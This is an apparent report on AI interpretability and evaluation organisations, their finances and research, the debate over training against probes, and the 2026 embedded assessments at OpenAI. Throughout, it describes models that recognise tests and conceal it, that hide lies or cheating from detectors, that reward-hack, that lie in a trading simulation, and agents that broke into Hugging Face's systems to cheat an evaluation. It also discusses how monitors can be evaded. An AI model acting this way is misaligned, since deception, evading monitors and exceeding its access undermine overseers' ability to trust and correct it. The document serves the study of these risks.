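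Thirteen days after Goodfire's paper, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to both a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible, which looks like a random mixture, but in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire, but the paper is still useful support from another group using a different method.

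In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They found that individual neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. If these results hold for larger models, labs will have a cheap additional tool.

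Goodfire gains little directly from this work. Every lab can read the paper, and Goodfire has put a public atlas of neurons online. The essay even undermines the approach behind Ember, because a sparse autoencoder is less useful when the network is already readable. Goodfire had moved on from Ember by then, so publishing the essay did less harm to its business than it would have in 2025. Still, a company that let its sales team choose its research would be unlikely to have paid someone to spend many months on this.

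### How much of the research serves products

Nine of Goodfire's research publications from 2026 give a rough estimate of how much of its research supports its products. Three clearly support something it sells: the Alzheimer's study, the work on hallucinations, and a method for checking training data before a model learns from it. Another three have no evident buyer: Cammarata's essay, the neuron paper, and a study of why larger models learn more.

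The other three could be counted either way. One describes software for recording the internal activity of a trillion-parameter model, one is about models whose written reasoning is partly for show, and one offers a way to tell when a model suspects it is being tested. Frontier labs might pay for all of these, and safety researchers would want them too. By this count, between a third and two-thirds of the published research serves products, and about half is a reasonable guess.

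The estimate is crude because it leaves out some publications and gives a short study the same weight as a year's work. It also excludes Goodfire's private work for customers, which probably makes the company as a whole more commercial than its publications suggest. But there is no sign that basic research has shrunk as the company has grown. Much of what Goodfire published in its first months, such as a map of the concepts inside Llama 3.3 that came out on the same day as Ember, was closely tied to the product. Its most ambitious basic research came after the $150 million round.

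Goodfire also raised that money less than a year ago. It hasn't yet had to choose between its researchers and its next round of funding, a choice that Conjecture faced within months.

### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer about a possible purchase or partnership, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. OpenAI did not buy Goodfire after the talks.

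A price of $5 billion would have been four times Goodfire's valuation in February. If that valuation included the new money, the investors in the third round owned 12% of the company and would have received about $600 million for their $150 million. A company valued at 15 times its yearly revenue needs about $333 million in revenue to be worth $5 billion. OpenAI had a different reason to value Goodfire, because it needed to understand its own models.

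OpenAI was also drawn to the basic research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Arora and colleagues had found that by the early 2000s, companies paid no more to acquire a startup with a strong scientific record. Goodfire may be an exception because its likely buyers are frontier labs, which have an urgent use for the science itself. This gives investors a reason to fund research that has no customer, since a lab might buy the company.

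A sale to OpenAI would have made it hard for Goodfire to work with other labs. In 2025 it had announced plans for joint projects with frontier model developers. Its researchers need a model's weights or detailed records of its activity to study its internals, and labs guard both closely. Google and Anthropic would have been very unlikely to share them with an OpenAI subsidiary. Anthropic would have profited from its shares but lost a research partner it had helped to fund. Goodfire also could not have served as an outside assessor of OpenAI's models, a role OpenAI gave it on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

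Goodfire's researchers might have learnt more inside OpenAI than they can now. Their neuron studies use models that anyone can download, and, as testingthewaters pointed out, outsiders can't know whether the same methods work on the labs' secret designs. As OpenAI employees, they could probably have tried those methods on the models that caused the breaches, but they might have had less freedom to share what they found. Robust Intelligence's team kept publishing after Cisco bought it, but a security company has less to lose from such papers than a lab has from papers about its own models.

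### Google DeepMind's change of direction

The team that McGrath founded at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious basic research even though it has no outside investors of its own and no product to sell. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would now choose practical problems that matter for the safe arrival of human-level AI, and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result.

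The team gave scientific reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what that meant for understanding the model. When the researchers tried practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For example, they had predicted that a detector built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They still found the technique useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

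AI models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at spotting tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. This method was far simpler than a sparse autoencoder, and it worked even though the researchers only partly understood the model.

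In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to have more impact on safety. The team now aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task to test its findings on, a limit much like the sprints Conjecture adopted in 2022. The team described basic science without clear milestones as "fumbling in the dark".

Google's shareholders want profits too, so DeepMind's team wasn't free of commercial influence. But its reasons were disappointing results and the possibility that human-level AI is only a few years away, which would apply equally to a non-profit. If a venture-backed company had made the same announcement, many people would have blamed its investors. The problems a group turns to are better evidence of its motives. DeepMind's researchers turned to how models can recognize when they are being tested and might hide their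 goals, problems that matter most for future AI. Some of Goodfire's applied work is on similar problems, but its work on disease follows what hospitals and biologists want to know.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed with the DeepMind team, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from modest, practical steps. The team called full reverse-engineering one bet among several and didn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. Goodfire's investors are now funding a version of that work, led by the scientist who started the DeepMind team.

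## The dispute over Goodfire's use of interpretability in training

In February 2026, the month of its $150 million funding round, Goodfire proposed using interpretability to control what models learn during training. Companies that build their own models have an obvious reason to buy this, since it could improve those models. But many safety researchers want to use the same tools to check finished models for deception, and they worried that models trained this way would learn to hide bad behaviour from the tools. If they are right, selling this research could make it less useful for safety.

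### How intentional design works

McGrath called the method intentional design and explained it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, change the training data and try again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

He gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also starts talking like a pirate. For each text, the training software calculates a gradient, which describes the small adjustments that would make the model better at predicting it. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to work out which concepts those adjustments would affect. The score for concept i is

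sᵢ = the average over the text of aᵢ(t) × (fᵢ · g(t))

Here g(t) is the gradient at word t, fᵢ is the direction inside the model that represents the concept, and aᵢ(t) is how active the concept is at that word. A score far from zero means the text would considerably change how the model uses the concept. McGrath's pirate text also strengthened encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

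A language model could then go through the list of concepts and, following written instructions, mark the arithmetic to keep and the pirate talk to discard. Applying those choices is harder. If the developer deletes the pirate part of the gradient, the model being trained learns to talk like a pirate through some other part of the network, because training on the texts still rewards it. McGrath calls this mistake "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients. He thinks a method will last only if it makes the lesson the developer wants the easiest one to learn.

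In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gave inoculation prompting as an example. Suppose a model can get a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in a test. If its instructions forbid this and it does it anyway, training rewards it for ignoring instructions. If the instructions allow it, the model can exploit the flaw without learning to ignore instructions. He said Goodfire was withholding some details of its own methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case they turned out to be dangerous.

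### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first detailed example used a different technique. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to get Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that anyone can download, to make fewer false claims. They asked it for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out each claim and marked it as supported or false.

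Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. Two of the probes find claims in an answer and estimate how likely each is to be false. If a claim looks doubtful, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes rate the retractions and corrections, and these ratings are used as a reward to train the model to make better ones.

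The reward comes from probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the replies of the model being trained. The model being trained can therefore raise its score only by writing replies that the frozen copy represents as good corrections, not just by rearranging its own internal activity.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from training the model to make fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The other 13 came from fixing the doubtful claims themselves. For each doubtful claim, the system also generated 32 possible replies and used the probes to choose among them.

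Prasad and colleagues got a reduction of about 31% from the original model, with no extra training, by giving it the same monitor and inserting its corrections. So a large part of the benefit came from monitoring the model in use, which the critics of Goodfire's training methods don't object to.

Calculating the technique's rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had used the web to check every reply. A business that wants a more accurate model would find that saving attractive regardless of its views on AI safety.

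Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had learnt to fool the probes. They ran the reward probes on the trained model's own internal activity and found that the probes chose good corrections about as often as when run on the frozen copy's activity. Gemini's separate grading confirmed that the model made fewer false claims. The model hadn't become evasive either, since it made about 63 claims per answer both before and after training. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on a test of general knowledge.

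The probes that look for false claims still worked on the trained model. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. Training did not directly reward the model for evading these probes, because the reward came from the ones that rate corrections. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than the check on the reward probes.

McGrath argued in the interview that a model could hardly have fooled the probes and Gemini together, because it would have had to predict what a smarter model would find on the web. This is convincing for facts that someone can look up, but not for a model's hidden aims, since a web search can't reveal whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. When Goodfire pushed the training too hard, the model became incoherent before the probes failed, so the experiment also can't show what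 would happen in a much longer training run.

### Why critics want to keep a test back

Suppose a model lies in 100 out of 1,000 conversations, and a detector catches 90 of the lies. If a developer then trains the model until the detector finds none, the model may have stopped telling those 90 lies, or it may have learned to tell them in a way the detector misses.

| | Actual lies | Lies the detector catches | Lies it misses |
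|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After training, if the model gives up all 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After training, if it gives up 60 and hides 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The model has improved in both cases, but the detector has become useless for checking it. The detector gives the same reading whether the model tells 10 lies or 40, and a developer who still believes it catches 90% of lies will conclude that almost none are left.

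A developer could tell these cases apart with a second detector that it never used in training. If that detector catches 90% of the remaining lies, it will find about 9 in one case and 36 in the other. This is why critics want developers to keep interpretability out of training and use it only as a final test.

Anthropic already uses interpretability to examine models before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If Anthropic had trained Claude to make those descriptions look harmless, a harmless description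 would have been much less reassuring.

Training has also hidden bad behaviour in a well-known earlier case. As the interviewer Nathan Labenz recalled on The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on its tasks. Cheating fell at first, but then returned and no longer showed up in the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". In a LessWrong post summarised by Longterm Wiki, Satya Benson applied the phrase to Goodfire and asked whether the company was managing the risk properly.

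### The replies

One interpretability researcher who had worked on such methods argued that using a model's internals in training was a normal part of safety research. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on a model's final answers, and the researcher saw no reason in principle to forbid training on its internal activity without first testing it. If it worked, it might let developers train a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, though a model's reasons are hard to judge from its answers alone.

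The researcher expected some versions to be much riskier than others. For instance, repeatedly retraining a probe to keep up with the model would push the model to become unreadable by any probe of that kind. A frozen probe is safer because researchers may be able to train a new one afterwards. The risk also depends on the purpose of the training, since training a model to write tidier code probably does less harm to later safety checks than training it to appear honest.

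A critic replied that if a developer trains only on a model's final answers, researchers can still look for problems in its written reasoning and then in its internal activity. They have nowhere else to look once the developer also trains on the internal activity. The critic also expected labs to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved it harmful, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm.

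The defender answered that researchers have many ways of reading a model, and that training against one might leave the others intact. This is plausible, but it is the main fact in dispute. In the table's worst case, a second detector helps only if it catches some of the 40 lies that the first one misses. In his essay for Goodfire, McGrath accepts that the field's most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models store concepts, so a model might evade several of them at once. He suggests using fast tools during training and keeping slower, more flexible ones for the final test, such as AI agents given plenty of time to investigate a model.

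Benson raised another possible defence, that choosing parts of a gradient is different from punishing a model for bad thoughts. A model that is punished when a detector fires has a direct incentive to avoid setting it off. In the pirate example, the developer only limits what the model learns from a text and doesn't penalise it for anything.

A commenter replied that this would work only if Goodfire could correctly interpret every part of the gradient, because the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts nobody understood. McGrath's account of why simple deletion fails supports this worry. If the labels cover nine-tenths of the pirate lesson, the model may still learn the rest through unlabeled parts of the gradient as it trains on thousands of texts. Goodfire's better algorithms may solve this, but the hallucination experiment isn't evidence that they do, because it used probes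 as rewards and never selected parts of a gradient.

Another commenter thought that some ways of tying rewards to a model's internal activity might eventually be very valuable. The human brain seems to do something similar with its own beliefs, since people feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Most people don't learn to switch this off as they grow older. The commenter thought AI researchers would need a general theory of which ways of doing this are safe, and doubted that Goodfire was working on one.

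McGrath partly agreed with the critics. He wrote in the online discussion that he would support using these techniques in a risky setting, such as training a frontier model, only if researchers found "a strong solution to the train/test issue". In the interview he said Goodfire should first make sure it doesn't harm Anthropic's plan to use interpretability as a test. He wanted to see serious auditing games, in which one team plants a bad behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that it might turn out nobody ever should.

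Goodfire and its critics agree that no lab should use the method on a frontier model yet, but they disagree about whether a company that profits from the method should be the one to decide when it is ready.

### Other results from 2026

A few days after Goodfire's experiment, the research organisation FAR.AI published a broader study, which McGrath and Balsam discussed on The Cognitive Revolution. It found that some ways of training against a probe did teach models to hide bad behaviour. The worst was to calculate gradients through the probe itself, because those gradients show exactly how to change the model to evade it. Using an inaccurate probe was also dangerous, because it put less pressure on the model to change its behaviour.

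The study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, later appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its results partly support both sides. The danger critics described is real, but it depends on the details of the training, as Goodfire argued. *Fixed or just hidden?*, a November 2026 paper on how safety penalties can favour concealed misbehaviour, cites the study.

In November, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did worse on questions about it, but by studying individual neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Although none of the training was Goodfire's, the study shows how the measure that guided training can mislead a developer, which is a good argument for keeping a test out of training.

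Using probes in training could also make them less able to detect cheating, a use that Goodfire's own later work supports. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), published in September, reports that models have a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a reward, and that probes can detect it as it happens. A developer could use such a probe to stop an agent or to train the next one. If training taught the next agent to cheat without producing the signal, the probe would no longer detect the cheating.

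Changing the training data may be a safer way to use what researchers learn. According to the research institute Ai2, Goodfire used Ai2's open models and data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements from training. Removing a bad example does not reward the model for evading a probe. A developer can still go wrong by repeatedly changing the data until one probe detects nothing, but this puts much less pressure on the model to evade the probe than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

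### Whether Goodfire's income depends on it

The commercial argument is about how much of Goodfire's business relies on selling these methods, and to whom. One critic was fairly confident that they were crucial to its revenue and sales pitch, citing several unnamed people who had worked with Goodfire or knew its staff well. A researcher who had spoken to Goodfire thought the methods were only one of several directions and not essential to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this.

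Goodfire's public statements support parts of both accounts. When it announced its February funding, Goodfire described intentional design as the first pillar of its work, but used the term broadly enough to include debugging models and monitoring them in use. It said it was only "beginning to invest more energy" in training. The next month, Balsam said on The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire's contracts started at more than $1 million and that much of its work adapting customers' models still used traditional training. He expected intentional design to take over more of this work in time.

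Balsam and McGrath have an interest in reassuring people, but their account is more specific than the critic's and fits the funding announcement. Most likely, Goodfire's income didn't depend on training with interpretability in early 2026, and the company hoped it would later. Outsiders may also hear too little from unhappy insiders. The critic said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath replied that these were no longer in the company's standard paperwork and declined to discuss the details.

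The critic couldn't see how investors expected to justify a valuation above $1 billion unless Goodfire helped train frontier models. McGrath said frontier labs would make terrible customers because there are only a few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and they could build a technique themselves after seeing how it worked. But he wouldn't promise never to sell to them. He said Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools, and that a good alignment method would be worthless if the labs that needed it couldn't use it.

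Balsam pointed out that Goodfire also sells tools for monitoring models in use, so making models impossible to monitor would destroy part of its business. This gives the company a reason to be careful, but a limited one, because a bank's monitor could still catch invented account details long after a frontier model had learnt to hide its aims.

The critic had predicted that a frontier lab would eventually get Goodfire's methods by buying the company. The Information reported that OpenAI explored buying it that summer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. That is some evidence that Goodfire's founders weren't simply looking for the highest price.

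Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI as one of its outside assessors. OpenAI describes Goodfire's main task as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

Monitoring a training run is different from rewarding a model for satisfying a probe. But if OpenAI's researchers keep adjusting the training until Goodfire's tools find no problems, they may end up with a model that passes the tools' checks but still has problems. Goodfire could reduce this risk by withholding some of its tools until training ends.

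## Apollo Research and the 2026 assessments inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI let four outside organisations in to assess its models. Two were companies, Goodfire and Apollo Research, and two were non-profits, METR and Transluce. Apollo had been a donor-funded project until that January, when it became a company and took investors' money. Its record shows how its research changed as it became a company, and the assessments show how the two companies and two non-profits fared when they asked the same lab for access.

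### Two ways to catch a scheming model

Apollo Research set out in May 2023 to study scheming. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) uses the term for an AI that secretly plans and acts to achieve aims its developers did not intend. Such a model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good test results can't rule scheming out. Apollo's evaluations team put models in situations where deception would benefit them. Its interpretability team tried to understand neural networks well enough to find deception inside them.

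For Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo's evaluations team showed that a language model playing a stock trader under pressure could act on an illegal tip and then lie to its manager about the reason. The British government's AI Safety Institute hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and Apollo looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's fine-tuning service before OpenAI released it. So parts of the evaluation work had a customer almost from the start, but the interpretability work did not.

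Donors paid for most of Apollo's first year. By May 2024, it had received money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, and its staff had grown from 7 to 15 in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024). Its leaders spent much more time fundraising than they expected. They also lost good candidates to industry because they couldn't make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries. Apollo tried to keep at least six months' spending in reserve, which is very little for research that may take years. Ho had argued that donations limit how fast a non-profit can grow, and Apollo's first year supports that argument.

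### Where the interpretability researchers went

Lee Sharkey, who was lead author on Conjecture's post about sparse autoencoders, continued that research at Apollo. His team found that training the autoencoders to preserve a network's output, not just its internal activity, made them better at picking out concepts the network uses.

The team also spent about nine months on a new framework for interpretability, and the method built on it gave mostly negative results. Apollo later concluded that it had tried the method on large models before being sure it worked on small ones. For its first six months, Apollo had kept all its interpretability work secret because the work might help people build more powerful AI. It later found that the lack of outside criticism had been a bigger drawback than it expected.

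In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* still listed interpretability among its research areas. The team's next major paper presented a method for splitting a network's weights into parts that each do one piece of its computation. By June 2025, Sharkey and two of his co-authors, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, had moved to Goodfire, where they published an improved version of the method. Apollo's website now sorts its work into science, monitoring and governance. The weight-splitting paper is still listed under *Scheming research*, but interpretability no longer has its own section.

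By this report's definition, Apollo drifted from half of the gap it was founded to fill while it was still a non-profit. The researchers left at least six months before it announced any investors. Money may still have played a part, since Goodfire had raised $50 million in April 2025 and Apollo had struggled to match salaries. Apollo's evaluations were also more successful. Governments and frontier labs were asking for them, while its most ambitious interpretability project had disappointed.

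The research continued at a venture-backed company that could afford it, so the field lost little. A donor who judged Apollo only by its own output would still see a loss.

### From fiscal sponsor to investors

Apollo was not a separate legal entity at first. It operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a project and handles its legal affairs. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It had been telling donors since 2023 that this might happen.

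Apollo gave demand as its main reason. It said the market for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly, and that a non-profit would struggle to serve it at scale. It also thought that safety tools were far behind what frontier models required, that catching up would take a much larger organisation, and that frontier AI safety would become a large market. Apollo didn't mention the difficulty of raising donations in the announcement, but its earlier account of its first year makes this a likely further reason.

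Fifty Years (50Y) led Apollo's seed round, the first substantial investment in a startup. It also led the first investment in Elicit. Ralston's Safe AI Fund, Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson also invested in Apollo. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take. It didn't publish the amount raised or the valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much revenue these investors need.

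Like Elicit, the new company had to buy intellectual property that donors had already funded. An outside firm valued what Apollo wanted to transfer, and the company paid the non-profit that amount. Ought took shares in Elicit, but Apollo's announcement mentions only compensation at the assessed value. Apollo planned to spend the non-profit's remaining money on its original mission, for example on the science of scheming or policy for keeping AI under control.

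Apollo said that donors would keep funding its governance team and some of its research, while the seed round would fund products. At Conjecture, by contrast, investors had paid for the researchers. Apollo also reserved board seats for directors with a special mandate to put the mission first.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, warned in 2023 that a product meant to subsidise research tends to pull researchers away from it, and that a company founded to test frontier models can end up testing ordinary ones. Apollo's structure looks like a response to both warnings. It created a separate product team and said it would first serve companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. It then plans to adapt its tools for a broader market, which is when the risk of drifting away from frontier work begins. The separate team keeps routine product work away from researchers, but it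 can't protect their budget if the product needs the money to survive.

### Whether watching coding agents helps with scheming

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI agents, starting with coding agents. Apollo advertises it at the top of its website, above the announcement of its OpenAI assessment. Hobbhahn and the company call such tools "AGI safety products" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Apollo says it works on problems whose solutions should transfer to much more capable systems.

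A bank might let a coding agent change its payment software overnight. In the morning, the bank would want to know whether the agent had deleted records, copied a password or switched off a test it couldn't pass. A monitor has to read a long record of the agent's actions and distinguish harmful steps from ones that only look odd, ideally before the harm is done. Someone watching a far more powerful AI would face the same tasks. If Apollo gets good at them now, the bank will have paid for practice that Apollo would otherwise need donors to fund.

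This is a better argument than Conjecture could make for transcription software, and probably better than Elicit can make for health economics. The customer wants to catch agents doing things they shouldn't, which is close to what Apollo was founded to study. Apollo could also learn from customers how agents misbehave in ordinary work, which is hard to learn from artificial tests.

The main doubt is about agents that hide what they're doing. Most of what the bank sees will be carelessness, and a careless agent leaves a plain record. A scheming agent might know about the monitor and plan around it. Apollo accepts that scheming is getting harder to detect, and Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading. In a governance paper that May, Apollo Research (2026) explained that testers often learn that a model suspects a test because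 the model writes this in its reasoning, as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 have done. More capable models will probably be better at leaving such suspicions out of their reasoning, which would also make a monitor that relies on an agent's written reasoning much less useful.

It also matters how many false alarms customers will tolerate. Suppose the bank's agents take a million actions a month, and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. The bank's staff have to review 1,000 false alarms a month, or about 50 every working day. They might ask for a setting that wrongly flags only one in 10,000, which leaves them with about five a day. But that setting will miss more of the faint signs that something is wrong. If sabotage happens only once in several years, the bank may never notice that the monitor has become less likely to catch it.

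Apollo's researchers could check for this better than its customers could. The researchers have trained small models to scheme in order to study them, and could test Watcher on such models. No customer is likely to order that test, so whether it happens will depend on how much say the research team has over the product.

### The research before and after

Apollo's most influential work before 2026 was a series of tests on frontier models. In 2024 it showed that several could scheme in controlled settings, and it tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to measure how well special training reduced scheming.

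Apollo has continued this line of research since the conversion. In July 2026 it and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then recorded which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. No bank would have commissioned this basic research into how training shapes a model's motives.

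| Period | Scheming and evaluations | Interpretability | Policy and products |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to May 2024, donor-funded | Deception demonstration, tests for the British government | Three papers and a research agenda | Advice to governments |
| June 2024 to 2025, donor-funded | Scheming study, o1 tests, study of anti-scheming training | Paper on splitting up weights | Work on AI that labs use internally |
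| 2026, company | Reward-seeking study, GPT-5.6 assessment, plans for work inside labs | No longer a main area | Paper on models that recognise tests, Watcher |

This list shows no sign that investors have pushed the scheming research aside. But Apollo had been a company for less than a year, and some of the work it published in 2026 must have begun when donors were funding it. It had also just raised money, which is when a startup is most free to choose its own work.

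The more visible change is how much of the work depends on OpenAI. Apollo and OpenAI worked together on the 2025 study, the reward-seeking study and another on how models behave when they know someone is overseeing them. Apollo couldn't have done the reward-seeking study alone, because only OpenAI had the intermediate versions of o3. This dependence began before the conversion, and a non-profit would have faced it too.

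### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the labs

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that such tests come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a lab is still using a model internally. The model might sabotage its successor, for example. The danger also depends on the lab's precautions, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo thought that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

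The attack made the labs more willing to let outsiders in. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access its employees have, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over the labs' decisions.

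GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, set out a useful outside standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It recommended that such assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months, and that evaluators have a clear way to escalate disputes. It also recommended that the assessments cover how a lab monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned.

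### The terms of the four assessments

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. The table compares the main terms. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation | Non-profit | Non-profit |
| Purpose | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Monitor, debug and align training runs | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
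| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks |
| Staff | Six people | Interpretability researchers, number unclear | Unclear | People whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and employees | Models' internals, studied with Goodfire's platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
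| Publication | Two public reports, with redactions | Findings as the work proceeds | Findings, with redactions | One public report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public | The public and OpenAI |
| Who pays | OpenAI supplies tools and computing; any fee is unclear | Unclear | METR takes no payment for risk assessments | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing |

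Apollo Research has the most ambitious task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to investigate whether models ever try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo divided this question into four claims that a developer should be able to make: training didn't reward subversion, strong tests couldn't provoke it, no model attempted it while working inside the company, and someone would have noticed if a model had reasoned about it.

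Apollo set out its publication rules in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only with a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

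Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of its assessment in similar detail. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about that model. They can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. A broader assessment should follow in early 2027.

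METR refuses payment as a general policy. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists access and tokens (credit for running models) among the things METR accepts from labs, including OpenAI. Six people working on Apollo's assessment for four months, at $25,000 a month each, would cost about $600,000 before any computing. If OpenAI pays no fee, Apollo has to cover that with money from investors, donors or sales of Watcher.

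Goodfire's assignment differs from the others because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor way to tell the public whether they are safe, and Goodfire can hardly be impartial about training it helped to fix.

### The objections

Critics compared the terms with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the non-profit safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where most employees learn what their colleagues are worried about.

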